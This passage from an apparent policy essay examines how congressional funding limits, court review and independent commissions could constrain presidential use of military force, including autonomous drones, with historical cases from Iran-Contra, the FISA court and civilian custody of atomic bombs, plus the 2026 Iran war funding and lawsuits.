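In the 1980s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, wrote a series of limits on the program. The first, which the House passed 411 to 0 in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of" overthrowing that government. Because the limit covered only spending for that purpose, the administration continued the program by saying its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador.

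A year later, Congress capped the aid at $24 million, and in October 1984 it banned aid altogether, barring the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from supporting military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. Officials then moved the work to the staff of the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on foreign policy, and claimed that the council was not an intelligence agency.

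The money for the Contras came from outside the budget. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and private donors also contributed. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, also helped sell missiles to Iran at a markup and sent part of the profit to the Contras, who received roughly $3.8 million of about $16 million. The scheme became public in the autumn of 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a survivor, and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales.

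The Boland amendments carried no criminal penalties, so prosecutors mostly charged officials with lying to Congress and obstructing its inquiries. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and his superior, John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others.

The third text was broad, but it was easier to evade than the Cambodia ban because a few people could run the operation in secret, and it cost little enough for foreign donors to cover. The third text did slow the administration down, since officials would hardly have asked the Saudis for money if they could have used the Treasury. But Congress learned that they were evading it only through an accident and a leak.

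### Other ways round a funding limit

Presidents can also use money that Congress approved for something else. Spending laws allow the Pentagon to transfer several billion dollars a year between accounts for unforeseen needs, though not for an item that Congress has refused to fund. In 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. He moved $2.5 billion through the ordinary transfer power and took another $3.6 billion from military construction under an emergency declaration. The Supreme Court let the work continue while a lawsuit over the transfer went on. The 2027 House bill blocks most transfers until the Pentagon has sent Congress a baseline report, but the defense secretary can lift the block by certifying an emergency.

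Money that Congress passes outside the annual bills is a larger gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans gave the Pentagon an additional $150 billion in Trump's 2025 tax law. They used reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold (Michigan Public, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*, 2026), so the minority could not insist on conditions. Almost a year later, the government had committed only half of the money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. That would leave about $75 billion, roughly twice what the Iran war had cost by the end of July. The Pentagon could not lawfully spend all of it on a war, since Congress assigned much of it to things like ships and munitions.

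Emergency laws let some operations continue without an appropriation. The nineteenth-century Feed and Forage Act lets the military order food, clothing, fuel, transport and medical supplies on credit. The Antideficiency Act lets employees work without pay when lives or property are in danger, so troops stay on duty during a government shutdown. The American strikes on alleged drug boats continued during the 43-day shutdown in the autumn of 2025.

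To pay the troops during that shutdown, the administration also used about $8 billion in unspent research money and accepted $130 million from a private donor. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $202.9 billion for a year of pay and benefits, so the gift would cover less than six hours.

Better drafting can close most of these gaps on paper, for example by barring money "from any source" and overriding the transfer and emergency laws. It can do little to stop officials who are prepared to hide what they spend.

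### The 2026 fight over money for Iran

The House had previously voted for an amendment by the Democrat Ro Khanna and the Republican Matt Gaetz to bar Pentagon spending on unauthorized military action against Iran, The Intercept (2019) reported. Negotiators dropped the amendment from the final defense act.

In June 2026 Ryan proposed a similar ban. His *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) would have barred the Pentagon from spending 2027 money on force against Iran unless Congress declared war or passed a new authorization. It allowed defense against imminent attack, provided the president obeyed the 60-day limit of the War Powers Resolution. The House Armed Services Committee rejected it 30 to 26, according to Jewish Insider (2026). The Rules Committee, which decides what members may vote on, then kept it off the House floor by a vote of 7 to 4 (House Rules Committee, *Vote No. 380*). A majority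 of the full House had voted against the war that same month, so the amendment might well have passed if it had reached the floor.

The White House gave Congress a better opportunity on 24 June, when it asked for $87.6 billion in extra funds. About $67 billion was for the Pentagon, partly to rebuild weapons stocks, according to ABC News' *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war* (2026). Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* summarizes a May meeting of congressional staff at which legal experts suggested declining such a request or attaching conditions to it. The default favors Congress when the president asks for extra money, because Congress can refuse without holding a vote.

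House Republican leaders tried to avoid that bargain by using reconciliation again. On 22 July the House adopted a $95 billion plan by 216 votes to 214, PBS (2026) reported. Kevin Kiley, an independent who opposed it, told MS NOW that the money bill could do far more than a war powers resolution and that members were wasting the chance to influence the war. By late August, CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) described the outcome of the administration's broader $350 billion reconciliation request as uncertain. The fighting continued on money that Congress had already provided.

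By 20 November, Democrats were debating whether to use the next must-pass spending bill to cut off funding for the Iran war, according to *Iran war funding fight raises threat of December government shutdown* (Reed, 2026). Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) describes a draft from Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine that would bar new money for offensive force against Iran until Congress authorizes it. In return, Democrats would support billions of dollars to refill the Pentagon's weapons stocks. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said Republicans were looking at the proposal, but the parties had not agreed at the start of December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Congress in talks to restrict military funding against Iran*.

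As in 1973, the bargaining involves a deadline, a bill that the president needs and an exchange. But the 1973 ban covered money that Congress had already approved, while the Duckworth-Kaine draft targets new funds. If it passed in that form, the Pentagon could try to keep fighting on older money, including whatever it may lawfully use from 2025. Rosa DeLauro, who is expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee in the next Congress, doubted that a shutdown threat would work. "Shutting the government down does not end the war," she said. She is probably right, given how the military operated through the last shutdown.

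### Drones that Congress has already paid for

Control of the budget has been an effective check on rulers because an army of people needs new money every month for food and wages. Autonomous weapons, however, can be stored for years after Congress pays for them.

Suppose the 300 drones guarding a strait replace a carrier strike group, which is an aircraft carrier with its escorts and about 6,700 people. In 2013 Henry Hendrix, a US Navy captain, estimated that such a group cost $6.5 million a day to run. At that rate, a 90-day patrol would cost $585 million. If the drones need 40 technicians at $140,000 a year each, a support ship at $50,000 a day, and $1,000 a day in fuel and parts per drone, their patrol would cost about $33 million. Those inputs are guesses, but even if the true costs were three times as high, the drones would cost less than a fifth as much as the carrier group. If the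 Pentagon had already stored the fuel and parts, only about $6 million of the $33 million would be new spending.

A president could easily find the $6 million for the stocked patrol. The House bill's main operating accounts give the service secretaries and the defense secretary a total of about $72 million for "emergencies and extraordinary expenses", which they can spend for confidential purposes on their own certification. Money could also come from abroad, as it did when Saudi Arabia gave the Contras more than five times the patrol's cost.

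A ban on using any funds for the patrol would still legally apply, because the patrol needs fuel and paid technicians. But with fewer payments, fewer officials could refuse to sign one and auditors would have less to notice. A long war, however, uses up missiles and drones, and the White House had to ask Congress for money to replace them after only four months of fighting Iran. The budget check therefore seems likely to remain useful against large, long campaigns but to weaken against small patrols. It would be weakest against a coup at home, which could be over before any payment was due.

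Congress could limit autonomous weapons directly in its spending bills, but the fiscal 2027 defense bill does not appear to do so. Sections 8007 to 8043 of the House bill's general provisions restrict subjects ranging from tobacco prices to new research centers, but not autonomous weapons. The bill would instead give $1 billion to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's drone office, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Lawmakers put their limits in the separate policy bill. The House version would extend those limits to target selection and mission planning, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

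One condition in the House spending bill comes fairly close to a limit that would split command. It requires the defense secretary to certify that certain low-cost missiles have completed operational testing before the Pentagon signs a multiyear contract for them. This protects the Pentagon from buying missiles that don't work, but it doesn't affect who may order their use. To split command, a spending limit would have to bar the use of money from any source, including earlier years, to operate the weapons without a vote, because a ban on buying more would not affect those already in storage. Congress would also need to repeat the limit in the homeland security spending bill, since the defense bill doesn't fund border and immigration agents.

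## Asking judges to approve or stop the use of force

A spending limit needs a majority in Congress and takes effect only when a payment is due. A court can act without either, because one injured person can bring a case and one judge can order the government to stop. Judges could control force in two ways. They could rule on an operation after someone sues over it, though the operation would continue until they ruled. Or a law could require a judge's warrant before an operation begins, as American law already does for most wiretaps.

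American judges sign warrants every day, but in modern times they have nearly always declined to decide whether a war is legal. They were more willing at first. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that a navy captain had broken the law by seizing a ship on the president's orders, because the ship was leaving a French port and Congress had authorized the seizure only of ships sailing to one. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, found that courts took on such disputes before 1866 and retreated from them after 1945. The early plaintiffs had often lost a ship or its cargo, which probably made their cases easier because a judge could award damages without ending a war.

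### Why judges dismiss war cases

Under the political question doctrine, courts decline disputes that they consider assigned to the elected branches. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a case about Tennessee's voting districts. It listed six signs of a political question:

- The Constitution's text gives the issue to another branch.
- Courts have no workable legal standard for deciding it.
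- A ruling would first require a policy choice that judges should not make.
- A ruling would show a lack of respect for Congress or the president.
- There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
- Conflicting statements from different branches could embarrass the country.

A war can seem to show all six, although the Court warned in the same opinion that not every case touching foreign relations is beyond the reach of judges. In 2012 it went further in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, a dispute over whether the passport of a boy born in Jerusalem could list Israel as his birthplace. The justices held that courts must decide whether a president has broken a statute, even in foreign affairs. Anderson argues that this ruling makes the doctrine a much weaker defense for a president who misses the 60-day deadline in the War Powers Resolution.

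*Zivotofsky* did not change the rule on standing, which requires a person who sues to have suffered an injury the court can remedy. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members of Congress challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items. The Supreme Court held that losing the vote on the law had not injured them personally. It left an exception for legislators whose votes would have been enough to win if the executive had not nullified them.

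Judges can also find that a dispute is not ripe, meaning not ready for a court. In 1979 Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defense treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case was not ripe because the Senate had never voted on a resolution opposing Carter. He wrote that courts should wait for a "constitutional impasse" between the branches, and judges in later war cases have often used his test.

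### What happened to the lawsuits

| Case | Who sued, and over what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Holtzman v. Schlesinger*, 1973 | A congresswoman and Air Force officers, over the bombing of Cambodia | A trial judge ordered a halt; an appeals court reversed him |
| *Dellums v. Bush*, 1990 | 54 members of Congress, over a planned attack on Iraq | Not ripe |
| *Campbell v. Clinton*, 2000 | More than 30 members of Congress, over Kosovo | No standing |
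| *Doe v. Bush*, 2003 | Service members, parents and members of Congress, over the invasion of Iraq | Not ripe |
| *Smith v. Obama*, 2016 | An Army captain, over the campaign against the Islamic State | No standing, and a political question |

Representative Elizabeth Holtzman's lawsuit came closest to stopping a war. In July 1973 Judge Orrin Judd ruled that Congress had not authorized the bombing of Cambodia and ordered the Pentagon to end it. An appeals court suspended his order. Justice William Douglas revived it on 4 August, and Justice Thurgood Marshall suspended it again within hours, after consulting the rest of the Supreme Court. Four days later the appeals court reversed Judd by two votes to one. The majority said that judges lacked the information to tell whether the bombing was a new war or a tactic for winding down the old one. It added that Congress had in effect approved the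 bombing until 15 August by agreeing to a compromise that cut off the money on that date.

In 1990, when Representative Ron Dellums and other members of Congress sued over a possible attack on Iraq, the government argued that courts should not decide whether such an attack would be a war. Judge Harold Greene rejected this argument because it would make Congress's power to declare war depend on "a semantic decision by the Executive". He still dismissed the suit, because only about a tenth of Congress had joined it and the rest had not taken a position. On the same day, another judge of the same court dismissed a sergeant's suit over the deployment to the Persian Gulf, ruling that it raised a political question, which courts do not decide.

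The members of Congress who sued over Kosovo did worse. Applying *Raines*, the appeals court held that they had other remedies, since Congress could pass a law, cut off money or impeach the president. The judges disagreed about whether a court could ever decide what counts as "hostilities". Tom Campbell, who led the suit, told the Washington Examiner (*The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality*) that future administrations "will be emboldened" if Congress does nothing about Iran.

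A week before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the judges in *Doe v. Bush* saw no clear conflict between the branches, because Congress had passed a resolution authorizing force. They left open the possibility of intervening if Congress gave a president unlimited discretion to start wars.

The Army captain, Nathan Smith, supported the campaign but challenged its legality. He claimed that fighting an illegal war made him break his oath, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly held that this was not the kind of injury that lets a soldier sue. She also wrote that the court was "not well-equipped to resolve these questions" (quoted in Lee and Schonfeld 2025). An appeals court vacated her ruling in 2018 because Smith had left the Army.

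Most of these judges did not rule out deciding war powers cases, but they wanted either an objection from Congress as an institution or a plaintiff in real danger. German judges, by contrast, have ruled on deployments at the request of a single parliamentary group.

### Who could sue now

Congress has since supplied some of the conflict that Greene and Powell were looking for, when H.Con.Res. 86 put both houses on record against the Iran war. Congress could also sue in its own name. In 2020 an appeals court in Washington let the House sue alone over money that President Trump had moved to his border wall, although the Supreme Court vacated the decision after the wall's construction stopped. A suit authorized by both houses would be safer, because in 2019 the justices held that one chamber of Virginia's legislature could not assert a power belonging to both.

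A suit by the House would also need leaders willing to bring it. In July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution directing the speaker to go to court, but the speaker, Mike Johnson, thinks the War Powers Resolution is unconstitutional. A new House in January may be more willing. Representative John Larson's office (2026) announced in July that he would file his own suit, but he does not appear to have done so, and it would probably have failed under *Raines*.

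States might also be able to sue, though they are less obvious plaintiffs. The Supreme Court recently allowed Missouri to challenge a federal policy because it would cost a state-run institution money. Anderson suggests that California or Virginia might sue because their universities have to refund tuition to students the military calls up. At the congressional staff meeting that Brookings summarized, the legal experts thought employers of deployed service members had the weakest claim and service members themselves had the strongest.

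Courts in the Vietnam era consistently let soldiers facing deployment challenge the war. Even Judge Kollar-Kotelly found it logical that troops could sue over an operation that endangers them. But professional soldiers have careers to protect, and the Pentagon can end a case by reassigning the plaintiff. The law professor Michael Glennon was more pessimistic, suggesting in The National (2026) that a challenge would require a service member who refuses orders.

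Autonomous weapons would leave few such plaintiffs. If 300 armed drones guard a strait and 40 technicians run them from a ship beyond the enemy's range, hardly any American is in danger, and a technician who sued would be in much the same position as Captain Smith. A president could then argue that there are no "hostilities," and nobody on the American side would have a good case for saying otherwise.

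### The Iranian American suit

People affected by the use of force can still sue. On 24 September 2026 NIAC Action, an arm of the National Iranian American Council, asked a federal court in Washington to declare that the Iran war violates the clause that gives Congress the power to declare war. *Iranian American Organization Sues Trump to Demand End to War on Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the group also wants an order halting the war. The Senate rejected another war powers measure the same day, according to *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026).

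The complaint describes members of the group, including a US Army veteran, whose relatives in Iran have died or been injured in air strikes or cannot get adequate health care, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iranian-American group sues Trump over war* (2026), which reprinted an Al Jazeera report. The case was still pending on 4 December, when Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026) reported that the council and eight Iranians who had lost relatives were asking the court to rule that Trump had violated the Constitution.

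Plaintiffs will have difficulty establishing standing, because to win an order against future strikes they generally have to show that harm is close and likely. In 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who feared government surveillance because the harm was not "certainly impending". The council's president put the number of Iranians killed at 3,600 or more, roughly one in 25,000 in a country of about 90 million. A judge could therefore call the danger to any particular relative speculative. Families who have already lost someone have a clearer injury, but it is in the past and ending the war would not repair it.

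The appeals court in Washington has also dismissed suits by people harmed by American weapons. The owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the United States had bombed lost in 2010, and a Yemeni family suing over a drone strike lost in 2017. Janice Rogers Brown, one of the judges in the Yemeni case, agreed that precedent required the result but called congressional oversight of such strikes "a joke". The Sudanese ruling does give the council some help, because the judges distinguished whether an attack was wise, which courts may not decide, from whether the government had legal authority to make it, and the council is challenging only the government's authority.

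The administration has made that question easier to answer. It admitted in its letter of 1 May that hostilities with Iran began on 28 February, so a court need not define "hostilities", as Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, pointed out at the staff meeting. Brian Finucane, also at the meeting, suggested that the blockade could produce a case like those of the Civil War if the government went to court to keep a captured ship, because the owner would then be in court with a property claim. The government had avoided bringing such a case.

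### What a new law could repair

Bridgeman proposed using the annual defense act to shorten the 60-day clock, define "hostilities" and give someone the right to sue. A law could authorize either house to sue by a simple vote, without the speaker's cooperation. It could also let anyone injured by an unauthorized strike sue, including foreigners. But in 2021 the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm to have standing, even if a statute says they may sue.

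Better definitions would help judges who say they have no standard to apply. In 1982 a judge dismissed a suit about American military advisers in El Salvador because she felt unable to determine whether they were in hostilities. A law could instead make the limit depend on whether the military has sent more than, say, 50 armed autonomous weapons outside American waters with permission to fire, so that a judge would only have to count them.

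Deadlines might matter most, since the appeal over the Kosovo bombing ended eight months after the bombing did. Congress could send war powers cases to a special panel of three judges, require a ruling within two weeks and allow a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. It could also require that funding for the operation stop as soon as the panel finds a violation.

No statute could make a president obey a federal court order, because the marshals who enforce such orders work for the Justice Department, whose head answers to the president. Congress also could not abolish the parts of the political question doctrine that come from the Constitution, and the president would probably veto the law anyway. The threat of a suit may still do some good. Anderson thinks it is one reason presidents adjust their operations to appear to comply with the War Powers Resolution. An administration that expects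 to win every case by default has less reason to make those adjustments.

### The surveillance court's record

The closest American model for a warrant to use force is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to approve the surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. The chief justice picks its 11 members from sitting federal judges. Government lawyers apply in secret, usually with nobody arguing the other side. In an emergency, the attorney general can begin surveillance immediately and apply within seven days.

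From 1979 to 2012 the court approved about 33,900 applications and refused 11, so critics called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the count left out the changes judges had demanded. Over one three-month period, 24.4 percent of applications had changed substantively. The courts later began publishing fuller figures. In 2017 they reported that judges had denied 26 of 1,614 applications outright, denied 50 in part and modified 391, so they changed or refused almost three in ten. These figures are better evidence of influence than anyone has for the Bundestag's votes on deployments.

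The court is much worse at noticing when an applicant leaves something out. It approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. A judge reviewing strikes would depend on the military's file as the court depends on the applicant's. Any outside reviewer of the Minab strike would have depended on it too.

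### The proposal for a drone court

In September 2011 an American drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Aulaqi, a US citizen who had become a propagandist and, according to the government, a planner for al-Qaeda. His father had sued the year before to prevent the killing. Judge John Bates dismissed the case because the father lacked standing and the case raised a political question, but he was openly troubled that the government needed a judge's approval to tap a citizen's phone overseas but not to kill him.

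Senators took up that comparison in February 2013, at the confirmation hearing of John Brennan, who had overseen drone policy in the White House. Dianne Feinstein said she would look at proposals for a court modeled on the surveillance court, and Angus King objected to an executive that acted as prosecutor, judge, jury and executioner. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, also favored some outside check on strikes against citizens, but Congress never created such a court.

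James Robertson, a retired judge who had served on the surveillance court, argued that the Constitution has judges settle disputes between opposing parties, and that a secret request to kill someone is not a dispute. Supporters can answer that judges also issue ordinary warrants after hearing only the government's side, but the target of an ordinary warrant can challenge it later at trial, which is impossible for someone who has been killed. President Obama saw the benefit of involving a third branch but thought that having a court approve killings would raise serious questions about presidential and judicial authority.

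Jeh Johnson, a former top lawyer at the Pentagon, thought timing was a problem. A judge might assess whether someone belongs to al-Qaeda, since that rarely changes overnight, but whether troops could capture him instead of killing him, and how urgent the threat is, can change from one hour to the next. Johnson also expected judges to dislike signing death warrants. Some civil liberties lawyers worried instead that a judge's signature would make officials more comfortable about killing.

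The law professor Stephen Vladeck proposed letting families sue for damages after a strike, which would at least give the judge two opposing parties. Families of two Trinidadian men killed in the boat strikes are now trying something similar. They sued in Massachusetts for wrongful death and extrajudicial killing (Johnson, *Families of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit over drug boat strikes*, 2026), and one of their lawyers told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they also hope to prevent further strikes. In a separate case over government records, a judge ordered the administration in September 2026 to show him the secret memo justifying the strikes, which had killed 234 people in a year (Common Dreams, *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*, 2026).

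### Britain's double lock

Britain uses a "double lock" for its most intrusive surveillance warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to review the refusal.

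The commissioner applies the principles that British courts use to review government decisions, which is closer to checking the minister's reasoning than to making the decision afresh. Critics of the law thought this kind of review was too weak. It may be an advantage for military force, because a judge who can't assess whether a strike is wise can still ask whether the minister had evidence, considered the alternatives and stayed within the law.

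In urgent cases the minister can act alone, and a commissioner must rule within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the surveillance ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. A strike has no equivalent remedy, and Britain doesn't apply the double lock to strikes. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in Syria. No judge had approved the strike, and Parliament wasn't told until more than two weeks later.

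### Which decisions a judge could make in time

| Use of autonomous force | Time to decide | Could a judge approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting a named person | Days to months | Yes |
| Sending armed machines into a city | Hours to days | Yes, if a judge is on call |
| A patrol abroad with permission to fire | Days | Its legal limits, but hardly its military need |
| Firing during a battle | Seconds to minutes | No |

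Judges are best suited to reviewing strikes on named targets. The government had time to argue over al-Aulaqi for more than a year, and the evidence concerned one man's conduct, which is what judges assess in criminal cases. If the weapon finds its target by itself, the judge also has to examine how it will search. A drone that searches a city of a million people for one face and wrongly matches one person in 10,000 would flag about 100 strangers along with the target. A useful warrant would have to set the search area, the expiry date and the accuracy required, and say whether a person must confirm the match before the drone fires.

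Judges could also oversee domestic uses of force. Police already get warrants by phone or email, and Chief Justice John Roberts noted in 2013 that judges in one Kansas county had returned them in under 15 minutes. Judges know the law on police force, the people affected can usually prove an injury, and courts have been more willing to rule on troops in American cities than on wars, as in the recent National Guard cases. A judge on call could approve a plan to send armed robots into a particular district for 48 hours, but could not approve every shot they fire.

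Judges could not review each battlefield engagement. At the Iran campaign's opening pace of 1,000 targets a day, they would face as many cases in about 39 hours as the surveillance court handled in all of 2017. A judge could review the limits of a mission beforehand, such as whether the 300 drones may fire on boats outside the strait. But whether the patrol is worth the risk of war is the sort of policy choice that judges are supposed to leave alone under *Baker v. Carr*.

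The emergency exception needs the most care when force is used domestically. Seven days is a reasonable grace period for a wiretap, but a president could finish a coup in that time. For armed machines on American streets, the period would have to be a few hours, and the machines would need to shut down automatically if no judge had approved their use by then.

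## Giving an independent commission a vote

Judges and legislators mostly have to rely on what the military tells them about a weapon. An independent commission could employ its own engineers, test the weapon itself and read its logs every week. A few members with security clearances could study secret plans and vote over a secure line the same evening. They would stay in office through elections and recesses, so they would remember what the Pentagon had promised two years earlier.

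Commissioners are not elected and lack a judge's life tenure, so a president may find them easy to replace or ignore. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the closest precedent, took charge of the country's nuclear weapons in 1947 but lost custody to the military over the next 20 years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog for counterterrorism programs, lost its quorum within a week of a new president taking office.

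### The civilians who kept the atomic bombs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, after rejecting a bill that would have let serving military officers sit on its board. The commission's five full-time civilian members were responsible by law for developing, making and keeping atomic weapons.

The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) lists six duties of custody: accounting for the weapons, guarding them, inspecting them, repairing them, supplying them for training and letting scientists study them. The president, not the custodian, decided when to use a bomb, but the Air Force had to get it from a civilian agency before dropping it. This was practical with early designs because the nuclear capsule was a separate part, so the military could hold the rest of the bomb without being able to set off a nuclear explosion.

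The commission had no veto, because the 1946 act let the president order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it. Its custody of the weapons therefore protected the president's control over the generals but did little to constrain the president.

In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the military custody of atomic bombs. He argued that the people who would use the bomb needed to know its defects, and that divided responsibility could cause fatal confusion in an attack. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the bomb was not just another weapon. Truman sided with Lilienthal. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one (Wainstein, Cremeans et al., *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control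 and Warning, 1945-1972*, 1975).

Civilian custody was already limited in practice. By 1950 the commission had 11 people at one storage site, where about 500 military personnel guarded the weapons and did most of the technical work. That June, Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear parts for training, and soon afterwards he let it store similar assemblies in Britain. In April 1951 he transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force because Chinese and Soviet forces were massing near Korea, according to a Department of Energy history. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, called the White House after hearing about the military's request and learned that Truman had already decided.

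Under President Eisenhower the transfers became routine, as figures from Wainstein and colleagues show.

| Year | Held by the commission | Held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The commission did win one concession in 1955, when Eisenhower let it keep custody of bombs above 600 kilotons, even at military bases. It therefore had to send custodians to bomber bases and warships. The Pentagon complained that a civilian's presence on board could reveal to spies what a ship was carrying, so from 1956 the commission appointed ship captains and base commanders, the officers who might use the bombs, as its custodians.

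Speed was the other problem. In 1953 the commission had estimated that a transfer order could reach a storage site 12 minutes after the president acted, but the Pentagon thought this estimate assumed ideal conditions. A practice alert in June 1955 produced serious delays. Eisenhower then approved an automatic procedure, under which custodians would hand over every finished weapon once a senior commander declared a defense emergency. An agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense included a form for this, with blanks for whoever had declared the emergency and for a code word.

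The commission regarded the spring of 1956 as the end of any concerted effort to defend civilian control, according to a paper attached to a White House aide's 1961 *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. It gave up its last finished weapons in 1967. They were already at military sites, and the transfer cut 36 jobs and saved $293,000 a year.

The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that no single decision ended civilian custody. He attributes the change to the growing Soviet threat, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to new bombs with sealed nuclear parts. He adds that engineers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been a priority.

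That last point also applies to drones. A commission could hold a code without which the weapons would not fire, much as the Atomic Energy Commission held the capsules. But the armed forces would have good reasons to ask for a design that didn't need the code, especially if an enemy's drones reacted in seconds. The atomic precedent suggests that a commission should have a say in the design as well as the deployment. It would also need a veto, since Truman could overrule Lilienthal's successor without consulting him.

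### A watchdog that could only advise

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission recommended it, and made it independent of the White House in 2007. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for staggered six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The members can read classified files and publish findings, but they cannot stop a program.

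An advisory board can still influence policy. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded, by three votes to two, that the government had no legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The board also found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the program the following year. Edward Snowden's leaks had created most of the pressure, but the board had examined secret evidence for the program's value that the public could not see.

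On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, the White House emailed two of the board's three Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and Trump fired them on 27 January, according to their *Complaint* (2025). He also fired the third Democrat. One seat was already vacant, so the board had only one member left, a Republican, and it needs three for a quorum.

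LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May Judge Reggie Walton, formerly the presiding judge of the surveillance court, ordered the government to reinstate them. They went back to work, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) soon suspended the order while it considered the government's appeal. It then paused the appeal because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire members of independent agencies (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Trump won that case. In November 2026 the board members' lawsuit was still before the appeals court (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). By then LeBlanc and Felten had been in court for 21 months, and apart from several weeks in 2025 they had not been able to do their jobs.

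The government did not need the board's permission to watch anyone, so surveillance could continue without a quorum. The Election Assistance Commission, which sets voluntary standards for voting machines, had similar trouble in July 2026, when Trump removed all its members. Career staff could continue daily work, but decisions about standards were in doubt, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*.

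### How an overseer comes to serve the people it oversees

Capture by industry is harder to see than a president firing commissioners, which happens in public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and shape it for their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies, so they organize and lobby for it. The cost falls on many customers who each lose too little to fight it. Politicians supply the rule in return for votes and money.

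Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought people were too quick to blame capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they asked for evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry had intended this and worked for it. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where a compromised regulator still does some good.

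By their standard, the commission's loss of custody over atomic bombs is a doubtful case of capture. The military lobbied for the bombs for years, but once the Soviet Union could attack with little warning, one could reasonably argue that faster access served the public too. Making ship captains the commission's custodians looks more like capture, although a president and his advisers had approved the policy that led to it.

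With a commission on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon and its contractors would be in the position of the regulated industry in Stigler's theory. They would care about every decision, while the people most at risk from a bad approval might live abroad or not learn about it until the weapons were deployed in their streets.

The military could influence the commission by controlling what it knows. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission's custodians at bomber bases largely depended on Pentagon networks even to contact their own headquarters. A weapons commission that saw only the tests the military chose to share would be no better informed than a judge.

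Contractors could gain influence through the commission's staff. The engineers who understand targeting software mostly work for companies that sell it, and many would expect to return to those companies. Barring them from returning for three years, for example, would reduce the temptation to favor contractors, but it would also make good people harder to hire. Contractors could gain influence even if nobody were corrupt. The law professor James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, described "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to see problems as people in the industry do because they have similar backgrounds and social circles.

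The executive has the simplest method, which is to nominate people who already agree with it.

### Choosing, paying and protecting the members

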